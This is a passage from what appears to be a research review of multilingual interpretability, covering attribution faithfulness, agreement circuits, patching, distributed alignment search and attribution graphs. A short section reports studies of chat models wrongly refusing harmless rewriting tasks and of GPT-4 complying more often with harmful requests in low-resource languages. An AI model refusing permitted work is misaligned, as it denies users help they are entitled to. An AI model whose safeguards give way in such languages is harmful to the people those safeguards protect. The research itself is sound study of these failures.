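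Their tokenizer swap is much more convincing. They gave XLM-R the French model's tokenizer, with new token vectors to match, and kept the rest of the network. Comprehensiveness rose from 1.07 to 1.44 for integrated gradients, compared with 1.67 for the French model. The swap closed from about 60% to nearly all of the gap, depending on the attribution method. So tokenization, or something that changes with it such as the token vectors, affects faithfulness a good deal in French. But the result depends on how faithfulness is measured, because the gap between multilingual and monolingual models largely disappeared when Zhao and Aletras weakened each token in proportion to its score instead of removing the top-scoring ones.

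### ICE and the strange case of GPT-2 in Hindi

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had seven models judge whether texts in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic were positive or negative. They found no pattern of less faithful attributions in languages whose text is split into more tokens, which suggests that heavy splitting is not the main problem.

ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens and deletes or replaces the rest. It then calculates how much of the model's original signal remains:

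retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text).

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model rates a film review 0.78 positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" it gives 0.72, and with no text 0.50, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. Random words might do as well, so ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size and reports the share that the explanation beats. In the example it beats 46 of 50, a win rate of 92%. A win rate near 50% means the explanation is no better than chance, and a much lower one means its tokens are unusually uninformative.

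The table gives win rates for attention-based explanations, with the other tokens deleted. The numbers in brackets show token expansion, which is the number of tokens per character relative to English.

| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8% (1.8×) | 49.1% (2.0×) | 65.4% (8.1×) | 57.5% (10.7×) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% (1.3×) | 39.1% (1.4×) | 44.6% (2.5×) | 49.1% (4.2×) |
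| Mistral 7B | 53.5% (1.4×) | 65.6% (1.5×) | 53.1% (5.0×) | 60.2% (5.7×) |

Basu and Chakraborty highlight GPT-2's 66% in Hindi with gradients and 15.8% in French with attention. The two methods give similar figures within each language, with attention at 65.4% in Hindi and gradients at 14.8% in French. None of the three models shows a steady fall as token expansion rises.

The French result is shaky. The datasets contain different texts, so Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into French and German as a control. GPT-2's win rate was 15.8% on the original French dataset and 52.4% on the German one, but 37.6% and 34.1% on the translations. German no longer scores higher than French when the content is matched. Much of the low French score must therefore come from the dataset, which is why Basu and Chakraborty decline to rank languages. A separate analysis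 in the paper gives 49.0% for what appears to be the same French test, also keeping 20% of the tokens. The reported confidence interval for the 15.8% figure is 11.2% to 20.4%, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The translation control did not include Hindi, and the Hindi result has a different weakness because GPT-2 probably cannot judge a Hindi review at all. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages, and its tokenizer must have been trained on very little Hindi, since it cuts Hindi words into seven or eight pieces. Many of those pieces are smaller than a character, because the tokenizer works with bytes and a Hindi letter takes three of them. Even in English, GPT-2 got only 52% of film reviews right with the standard prompt, when guessing would give about 50%.

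An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. If GPT-2 bases its Hindi answers on punctuation or a stray English word, an attribution method can find that cue and get a high win rate. GPT-2's 66% is therefore weak evidence about how splitting words affects explanations of a model that does understand Hindi. Llama 3.1 and Mistral provide better evidence, and their attention-based explanations in Hindi are close to chance, at 44.6% and 53.1%.

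The ICE and tokenizer-swap results are compatible. Changing the tokenizer can change how faithful explanations are within one language, but token count is still a poor predictor of faithfulness across languages, because the model's competence and the test texts also differ.

### Turkish suffixes and Amharic roots

Where a tokenizer splits a word matters, as well as how finely it splits it. Altinok trained Turkish models with many tokenizers and drew heatmaps of their attributions. When the tokens followed morpheme boundaries, negation suffixes got high scores in sentence classification. In a task of finding names and dates, case endings and the apostrophes before them stood out. This makes sense because Turkish puts an apostrophe between a name and its case ending (*Ankara'dan*, "from Ankara").

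With ordinary tokenizers, the result depended on vocabulary size. On the smallest training corpus, a vocabulary of 2,000 entries gave 6.3 tokens per word, 32,000 gave 1.5 and 128,000 gave 1.14. The smallest tokenizer split *kullanmabilen*, a malformed word in one test sentence, into four pieces, and the score spread over all of them. A 32,000-entry tokenizer split it into two, and the score clearly peaked on one. Very large vocabularies cause the opposite problem. They keep *etmedi* ("did not do") as one token, so its negation has no score of its own.

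These heatmaps show single sentences, and an explanation that looks right to a linguist may still be unfaithful. On an English task, Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between win rates and agreement with words that people had marked as important. For the grammatical analysis heatmaps, Altinok adds up the scores of a word's pieces and spreads the total evenly over them, so these heatmaps also can't show which suffix within a word mattered most.

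Tokenizers that follow morphemes also tend to change how many pieces a word is split into, so either effect could explain the clearer Turkish heatmaps. Antall and Saha separate these effects in Amharic. Amharic, like Hebrew, changes the stem itself. For example, *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") share the root s-b-r but have different vowels. Each written character fuses a consonant with a vowel, so no continuous piece of text spells the root in both words. An attribution method that scores pieces of ordinary text therefore cannot score the root separately.

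Antall and Saha built a tokenizer with explicit root tokens, plus a control that made exactly the same number of pieces but assigned the roots at random. This lets them divide the gain over ordinary byte-pair encoding (BPE) into two parts:

total gain = (random roots − BPE) + (real roots − random roots).

The first part mostly reflects how finely the text is split, and the second reflects the value of the real roots. On finding names in news text, scored from 0 to 100, the total gain was 9.11 points, with 4.25 from the first part and 4.86 from the second. A second implementation gained only 1.25 points in total, with −3.39 from the first part and 4.65 from the second. The value of real roots was nearly the same both times, but a study that compared just two tokenizers would have found a large benefit with the first implementation and almost none with the second.

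They also varied how the model obtained one label for a word with several pieces. Every root-based tokenizer scored slightly below BPE when the model read only the first piece, but well above BPE when it averaged the pieces. Combining token scores into a word score involves the same kind of choice, although the task here was classification, not attribution. The effect was large only in small models trained from scratch, and was less than one point in two pretrained models. The effect of finer splitting also differed by language. It helped in Amharic up to about twice the usual number of tokens, but hurt at every level Antall and Saha tried in Hausa, which they tested without root tokens.

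Zhao and Aletras's tokenizer swap has the same limitation, because it changed both the number of pieces and where words were split. It shows that the tokenizer matters, but not which of its properties is responsible.

### Toxicity and refusal outside English

Most of this evidence comes from three tasks: judging reviews, comparing sentences and finding names. There seem to be few tests of attribution on safety decisions outside English, and most of the available ones concern small classifiers that detect abusive text.

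Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers to base their decisions on words that people had marked as hateful. They used one model for English and another for Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. In English, attention matched the human markings best, with an overlap of 0.33 when they selected a fixed number of top tokens (1 would be a perfect match). In Hinglish, attention fell to 0.11, while LIME rose to 0.27 from 0.09 in English. The best method in English was therefore not the best in Hinglish, but the models and datasets also differed, so language may not be the reason.

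Their faithfulness measure was the fall in the classifier's confidence after removing the highlighted tokens. For integrated gradients in Hinglish, confidence fell by 0.41 when they removed a fixed number of tokens and by 0.82 when they removed every token above a threshold. Changing the selection rule doubled the apparent faithfulness, and neither number is easy to interpret without a random selection of equal size for comparison. *MUTEX* (2026) applies integrated gradients to toxic text in Urdu and *ToxiTrace* (2026) uses gradient-based explanations in Chinese, but each covers only one language.

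For refusals, the closest study is *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines chat models that wrongly refuse to rewrite hateful text in a harmless way. In Spanish, Chinese, French, German and Korean, the refused texts had about as many tokens as the rest, so length doesn't seem to trigger these refusals. The comparison does not identify which words do. A direct test would be to translate prompts like the Python question into many languages, delete every piece of the word for "kill", and check whether the same chat model stops refusing.

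## Grammatical agreement circuits compared across languages

The cleanest tests of whether typological distance changes how a model works use grammar rather than safety behavior. In subject-verb agreement, the form of the verb depends on the subject, as in "he speaks" and "they speak". Linguists know which languages require this, every example has a right answer, and changing the subject changes that answer predictably. Refusal has none of these advantages. Tests of agreement can show whether a mechanism found in English also exists in languages with different grammar, but applying that finding to refusal requires a further argument.

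### Patching one attention head at a time

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues use activation patching on prompts that resemble entries in a conjugation table. The Spanish verb *meter* ("to put") has the forms *tú metes* ("you put") and *yo meto* ("I put"), which a tokenizer may split into met + es and met + o. The "clean" prompt specifies the present tense of *meter* and ends in *tú met*, so the next token should be *es*. The "corrupted" prompt ends in *yo met*, so the next token should be *o*.

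The experimenters store every attention head's output on the clean prompt, then patch these outputs into the corrupted run one at a time. This shows which heads carry the information about the subject.

To measure the effect, they use logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the clean prompt's ending minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's ending, here *es* minus *o*. Minimal-pair recovery is then

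recovery = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted).

Suppose Δ is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt, and 1 on the corrupted prompt with one head patched. Recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so this head alone restores half the difference. A head with no effect scores 0, and a head that pushes toward the wrong ending scores below 0.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) patched activations in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and found that attention head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both English and Spanish. The head's output separates singular from plural subjects along one direction, and a few MLP neurons then respond to this direction. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. When they took the direction from English sentences and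 added it to the model's activations on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to the plural verb. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects switched the verb to singular. They found a corresponding head in two other Gemma models. But English and Spanish both mark number on these verbs, so the study doesn't test what happens when the grammar differs.

### Twenty-nine languages, and English in between

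Gidi and colleagues compared 29 languages in six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). Present-tense verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages. They don't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and in English they change only in the third person singular. The researchers varied the subject in four ways, such as "I" versus "you" and "he" versus "they". For each language, they mapped how much each attention head matters, ignoring the sign of its effect, and then calculated the correlation between the maps of two languages in the same model.

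Among the 24 languages with agreement, the correlation between pairs averaged 0.59. This average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which subjects the prompts contrasted and the direction of patching. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs must have correlated only weakly.

It is hard to say whether 0.59 is high, because some heads matter for almost any task, so even unrelated tasks can score well above zero. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a small BLOOM model on completing sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". Head activity in English and Chinese correlated at 0.72, but head activity on two unrelated English tasks still correlated at 0.48. Gidi and colleagues used a different measure, so the 0.48 is a reason for caution about their 0.59 but can't serve as a threshold for it.

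Gidi and colleagues also do not report a second baseline, the correlation between two sets of prompts in the same language. If two Spanish samples correlated at 0.65, then 0.59 across languages would mean almost complete sharing, but if they correlated at 0.95, there would be a substantial difference to explain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows that sampling alone can produce partial overlap. Its agreement circuits for common and rare words overlapped only partly, but about as much as circuits from repeated samples of equally common words.

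Minimal-pair recovery requires two competing verb forms, which Swedish does not have. To include languages like Swedish, Gidi and colleagues also measured how much patching raises the logit of the correct form. In every model family, languages with agreement resembled one another on this measure much more than they resembled the four languages without it. Shared ancestry alone is unlikely to explain this, because three of the four are Scandinavian and have close relatives, Icelandic and German, in the agreement group.

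The most convincing result comes from English, which belongs to both groups. "I speak" and "you speak" have the same verb form, so the model can produce it without identifying the subject. "He speaks" has a different form, so the model has to identify the subject and carry that information to the end of the prompt. In all six models, the English maps resembled those of agreement languages more closely when the contrast involved the third person singular. The language, its share of the training data and the tokenizer are the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain the change.

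Among the agreement languages, the average minimal-pair correlation is 0.59 both for the two contrasts that change the English verb and for the two that do not, so the first two are not simply more alike in every language.

The low similarity in the remaining cases is less informative. When the correct verb is "speak" in both prompts, patching has almost nothing to restore, so the resulting map may be mostly noise and would then correlate poorly with any other map. The same applies to Swedish and Chinese. Low similarity is expected if the model performs no agreement operation in these cases, so it is not evidence that the model uses different heads for agreement.

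Gidi and colleagues also checked where the important heads get their information. In agreement languages, these heads put about 29% of their attention on the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without agreement. When a head was important in two agreement languages, its attention profiles had a similarity of about 0.93. A high similarity is unsurprising because each profile consists of only three shares (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last is always the largest. Even the average profiles of languages with and without agreement, which are supposed to differ, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

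### What the last-token filter leaves out

Patching works best when the two prompts line up token by token, so Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the last token. This filter keeps *meto* and *metes* but excludes *conozco* and *conoces* ("I know" and "you know"), because the tokenizer splits them into con + oz + co and con + oces.

The filter could leave an unusual sample of verbs in agglutinative languages, because it drops pairs whose forms differ in token count. In Turkish, *okuyorum* means "I am reading" and *okuyor* means "he or she is reading". The third person singular has no ending, so if a tokenizer splits the first form at the morpheme boundary, into okuyor + um, that form has one more token than the second and the filter drops the pair. If the tokenizer produces oku + yorum and oku + yor, the pair stays in. The surviving verbs would then be those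 in which one token combines tense and person, even though Turkish, as an agglutinative language, marks them with separate morphemes. Finnish has a further problem because the stem itself can change, as in *luen* ("I read") and *lukee* ("he or she reads").

The filter depends on the tokenizer, so each model is tested on somewhat different verbs. A second filter removed every example that the model got wrong. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh dropped out of the analysis because no model had 50 usable prompts left in any of them. Of the 24 remaining agreement languages, 20 are Indo-European, and the others are Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Estonian.

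The prompts also simplify the grammar. They always include the pronoun, which speakers of Turkish and Spanish often omit, and they vary only person and number, while a Turkish verb can express several more categories. The study is good evidence that models share agreement heads across mostly European languages, but much weaker evidence about words with long chains of suffixes.

### Learning a direction in one language and using it in another

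An attention head shared across languages could still write its information in a different form in each one. Researchers can test for this by finding a direction that controls agreement in one language and checking whether it also does so in another.

Copying individual neurons may fail even when the network holds the information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It stores the inputs in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. For inputs (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. The network answers yes if their sum is above 1.8.

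Suppose a researcher wants to change the first input from 0 to 1 inside the network. Copying the first neuron from the (1, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays no. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates again, the result is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes yes.

In a real model nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by training. In the simplest version it learns a single direction **a** of length 1. If **b** is the activation from the prompt the researcher wants to change and **s** is the activation from the other prompt, the intervention is

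new activation = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**.

Only the component along **a** changes. Training adjusts **a** until the model predicts the word that fits the other prompt.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, applied DAS to 15 languages in four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied three constructions:

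- Number agreement: "The man near the cabinet is", but "The men near the cabinet are".
- Pronoun gender: "James lied because he", but "Mary lied because she".
- Missing objects: "I know that she saw" needs an object, but "I know what she saw" can end there.

They trained a direction at each layer and sentence position in one language, then applied it in the others. A direction for grammatical number trained in English transfers if it also changes the model's prediction in an Italian sentence from *è* ("is") to *sono* ("are"). The score measures how far the intervention shifts the odds toward the new word.

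The controls rule out some trivial explanations. A number direction should not affect pronoun gender or the model's preference between the words in a random pair, such as "give" and "dog". Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the effect in either control, for every construction and model. A number direction should also work on verbs not used in its training, such as "has" and "have". It did so across languages, so DAS is unlikely to have found only translations of particular words. For missing objects, the corresponding check mostly showed no significant difference from the random word pairs.

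### Does typological distance weaken transfer?

Boguraev and colleagues then used a regression to predict the transfer score from typological distance, model size and their interaction. They used lang2vec's syntactic feature vectors to calculate distance. Each number below is the estimated change in the score when two languages are one standard deviation further apart.

| Construction | Languages | Position in the sentence and coefficient |
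|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | the man/men −0.58; near −0.56; the cabinet −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James/Mary −0.46; lied −0.32; because −0.50 |
| Missing object | 7 | that/what −0.54; she −0.78; saw −1.04 |

Greater distance meant weaker transfer at all nine positions (p < 0.001 for each). The largest coefficient deserves the least weight because it comes from a position with data from only five languages. Boguraev and colleagues had to leave out German and Dutch there because those languages put the verb at the end of these clauses.

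At three of the nine positions, distance mattered more in larger models. At "lied", the coefficient is −0.32 for a model of average size and −0.48 for one a standard deviation larger. The four models come in only two sizes, about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, so this trend may not continue in much larger models.

Typological distance predicts transfer here, but it may not be the cause. Boguraev and colleagues found that it correlates with shared vocabulary and token overlap, and they had too few languages to separate their effects. Transfer between languages with different scripts was still above the controls, so token overlap can't be the whole explanation.

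Only one model, mGPT, allowed a test of the effect of training data. Languages grammatically closer to the rest of the sample tended to give and receive more transfer (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). Transfer correlated weakly with the amount of training text for number agreement (0.23) and missing objects (0.20), but strongly for pronoun gender (0.72). This exception matters because pronoun gender covers the most languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Most of the 15 languages also have plenty of text online, which makes an effect of scarce data hard to detect.

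The regression also has no separate term for directions used in the language they came from. If it includes these cases, which have a distance of zero and the strongest effects, part of the slope reflects only that directions work best in their original language.

The training method may matter too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that DAS, trained as Boguraev and colleagues trained it, often moves the output further than replacing the entire activation does. On one benchmark of English grammar tasks, its median score was two to three times that of full replacement. The excess comes largely from the training objective, which keeps rewarding a bigger effect, and most of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained toward the effect the network itself produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that a learned direction can also work through a pathway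 the model normally leaves unused. If such extra effects depend on details of the training language, they would be weaker in languages distant from it, which would make the slope steeper. Retraining the directions with Tanyel and Ayvaz's objective would show how much of the slope remains.

Rahbar (2026) offers the strongest counter-evidence in *The Score Is Not the Structure*. Rahbar trained probes to recognize correct agreement in 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM. As expected, probes transferred less well between more distant languages (r = −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, were no better than guessing even in their own languages. Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Dropping them also narrows the range of distances, which weakens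 a correlation by itself, so we can't tell from these data how much of the trend came from bad probes.

Steering gave a clearer result. A language's own direction strengthened the model's preference for the correct sentence by 6.2 nats (units of natural-log probability) more than a random direction did, compared with 2.9 nats for directions from other languages. The advantage seemed to shrink with distance between languages (r = −0.22), but the p-value was 0.155 when Rahbar treated the 17 languages as the units. Treating all 272 ordered language pairs as independent gives a p-value of 0.0006, which overstates the evidence because each language appears in 32 pairs.

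Boguraev and colleagues partly allow for this problem by estimating how good each language is overall as a source and as a target. But closely related languages also have similar distances to all the others, so the study's p-values are probably still too low. Rahbar's result is compatible with theirs, since the trend is in the same direction and a sample of 17 languages can easily miss a moderate effect. In studies of behavior, according to the overview in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), typological similarity also predicts how well skills carry over, even after accounting for the amount of data, and word order is especially important. Transfer is therefore probably weaker between distant languages, but it is uncertain how much weaker it is and how much of the difference grammar causes.

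### Shared features and an English-only step

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared SAE features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes to detect concepts such as plural or past tense, then listed the 32 features that most influenced each probe. The overlap between languages reached 50% (shared features divided by all distinct features on the lists), or about 21 shared features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

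Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small set accounts for most of the drop. But Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe had little effect on what the model wrote. They could still change number, tense or gender in translations between English, French, German and Turkish by setting a single feature to an unusually high or low value, though this did not always work and sometimes produced nonsense.

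Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for an operation that only one language needs. They had Qwen2-0.5B continue sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", where English requires "walked" but Chinese repeats the verb unchanged. In both languages, a few late attention heads copied the verb. Two other heads favored past-tense forms and were often active in English but not in Chinese.

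The last MLP layers were essential for the English ending. Ablating them reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the past form to the present form from 97% to 47%, which is about chance. In Chinese, the model ranked the correct verb first in 25% of cases before the ablation and 24% after. The low starting point makes the Chinese result less secure, but the contrast is still large. The model seems to use the same circuit in both languages to find and repeat the verb, with an extra step in English for the ending.

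### From agreement to refusal

A researcher who had studied only Chinese would have missed the past-tense step. Safety researchers, who study mostly English, could likewise miss components that other languages use. Patching can find a component only if the prompts make the model use it, and English prompts leave out many operations that other languages require. In Turkish, for example, the model has to extract "not" from the middle of a verb. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has singular, plural, and a dual for exactly two things. A number direction from English might work less well in Arabic, and researchers could not tell why from the poor transfer alone.

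Refusal, though, need not depend on inflection. A dangerous request means the same thing in Chinese, where verbs have no endings, as in Turkish, where they may have several. Once a model has identified a request as harmful, there is no obvious reason why the step to refusal should vary with grammar. Grammatical differences are more likely to matter earlier, when the model parses who is doing what and whether the sentence is negated. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that concepts shared across languages help explain why training a model against toxic output in one language also works in others.

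We can also learn little from the agreement studies about the languages with the largest known safety gaps. Gidi and colleagues kept only examples that the models got right, and Boguraev and colleagues chose mostly widely spoken languages. Neither study includes Zulu, Bengali, Swahili or any other low-resource language in which GPT-4 complied more often. Scarce training data may matter more than grammar in those languages. For the assistant direction, Yoo and colleagues found that the distance between a language's vocabulary and English's was no longer significant once they controlled for the language's share of web pages. It would be even harder to tell whether grammar or scarce data caused a failure in Zulu than in Yoruba, because Zulu also has a kind of agreement that English lacks. Its verbs agree with the subject's noun class, and there are more than a dozen classes.

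## Tracing whole computations through shared middle layers

The agreement experiments tested one attention head or one direction at a time. To follow a whole computation from the prompt to the next token, researchers also need to identify the steps in between and how they connect. Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for this in March 2025, and one of its first uses was to compare how a model answers the same question in three languages.

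### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs, whose neurons are often hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. It has sparse features like an SAE's, but it uses them to predict what will come out of an MLP from what goes in. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

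MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum of a(f) · d(f, ℓ) over all features f in layers 1 to ℓ.

Here a(f) is the feature's activation and d(f, ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes having many active features.

Replacing every MLP in this way gives a "replacement model", which only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore add error terms for each prompt they study to make up the difference exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, at their values in the original run.

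With attention frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t),

where w is a fixed weight for that prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes the French word *grand* gets input from a "large" feature (activation 3, weight 0.4), a "French text" feature (activation 2, weight 0.3) and an error term worth −0.2. Its total input is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.6, so most of it comes from the "large" feature.

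An attribution graph shows all these influences, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behavior. They then manually group features with related meanings.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

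### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and helped select "large", *grand* or 大.

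Of the 27 features in the groups labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so a feature could be active in every language without mattering much to the answer in each. The 27 features were selected for being multilingual, so we can't use the 20 out of 27 figure to estimate what share of all features the languages have in common.

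The intervention tests are stronger evidence. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. Inserting features for "hot" in place of "small" made it give the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the output language and left the rest of the computation intact. The synonym swap required about four times the features' normal activation, but this was similar in all three languages.

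To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the earliest and latest layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that overlap grows with the length of the text. In translated English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. This suggests that overlap grows because the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, not just because longer texts give unrelated features more chances to fire.

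### English as a pivot, or a space that belongs to no language

A rival account is that models work in English internally and translate at the end. The main evidence comes from the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and uses the model's final step to turn it into probabilities for the next token.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. When the model had to translate French *fleur* into Chinese, the lens showed nothing relevant in the first half of the layers. The probability of English "flower" then rose sharply, and the correct 花 overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues propose three phases, in which the model processes the input, works with concepts, and then produces words in the output language. On their account, the concept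 space is abstract but closer to English than to other languages, and they don't conclude that the model translates into English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centered account. They had four larger models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on more languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words like "the" and "of" mostly did not in Aya and Llama 3.1. Steering vectors made from English text also worked better than ones made from text in the output language. This could mean the models choose topics in English, but they may just represent English more cleanly, which would make the English vectors less noisy.

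The logit lens can't easily distinguish between the two accounts. Lindsey and colleagues found that multilingual "large" features are more strongly connected to English output words than to French or Chinese ones, so the logit lens would show English even if the features themselves belong to no language. They conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features and defaults to English output.

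*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same activations and found that the logit lens gave far more weight to English than a method that identifies the language whose typical activations are closest. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual family tested, both methods gave English little weight. Evidence for an English pivot in Llama 2 may therefore have little bearing on newer models trained on more languages.

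Middle layers can share features across languages and still retain information about the input language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) averaged Llama 3.2 1B's activations over each sentence's tokens. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences were closest to the average for their own language. Traces of the language can survive alongside a shared representation of meaning because the residual stream keeps adding to the original token vectors.

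### Models trained on chosen language mixes

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to test whether English dominance in the training data creates the shared space. Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The team trained four of them on text that was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and a fifth on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. They trained the transcoders on balanced text so that the features would not favor English.

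They scored each feature by how evenly its activations spread across the five languages, using normalized entropy:

score = −Σ p(l) · log p(l) / log 5,

where p(l) is the share of the feature's active texts that are in language l. A feature active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active in a single language scores 0.

In all the main models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared space can therefore develop without English or any other dominant language. This does not settle whether English has a special role in a model trained mostly on English. Martins and Dunn cite earlier work that found that Chinese was the main internal language in a Chinese version of Llama, which suggests that whichever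 language dominates the training data can take that role.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property, but the pattern was absent from their four-layer models, so it seems to require some depth. They also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language are specific to English too, with more overlap in models trained on more English. These percentages don't fit their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if those texts were split evenly between the two.

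### Weak signals from split words

Harrasse and colleagues argue that models with shared middle layers still do worse in Arabic mainly because the shared features get a weaker input. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, yet it used 1.97 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.53 in English. It also put token boundaries in worse places. For example, it split the Arabic for "the radar" into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, which cuts across the boundary between article and noun. By their count, 89% of Arabic tokens were meaningless fragments, compared with 58% in English. Tokenizers trained on one language at a time did about as well as the shared one, so the researchers attribute the problem to the structure of Arabic words rather than an unfair share of the vocabulary.

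The graphs show layers 0 to 3 reassembling Arabic words from fragments, while in English the same layers can already process meaning. Harrasse and colleagues also found weaker direct connections from Arabic tokens to the shared features needed for the answer. This second finding is less informative than it looks, because a fragment like *ad* should have little direct connection to a concept even if the model reassembles the word perfectly two layers later. The answer features themselves were also less active in the other languages than in English, which is more relevant.

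The 90% English model failed in Arabic when asked for the opposite of "men". Its graph lacked a group of features linking men and women, which appeared in Arabic once the share of English was down to 50%. Where models failed, the features for repeating "men" tended to be stronger than those for "women". In another test, the 20% English model failed only in Arabic to name the category that football, cycling and baseball belong to. Its sports features were too weak in that language.

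The researchers repaired both failures by boosting the features for the right answer, and in the first case also suppressing the features for copying. But they tried strengths up to 30 in each direction until one worked. Features that promote "women" will produce "women" if boosted hard enough, whatever caused the original mistake. The repairs show that the rest of the Arabic computation can use these features, but they do not show that split words caused the failure.

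In a further experiment, the model was trained on more text in Arabic, German or Chinese to see which features changed. Most of the large changes were in the late layers that turn shared concepts into words of a particular language. The extra training also improved word assembly in Arabic and German, but Chinese became more fragmented. Split words are therefore only part of the explanation, and a weak connection from the shared layers to the output also matters.

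### When the output language becomes fixed

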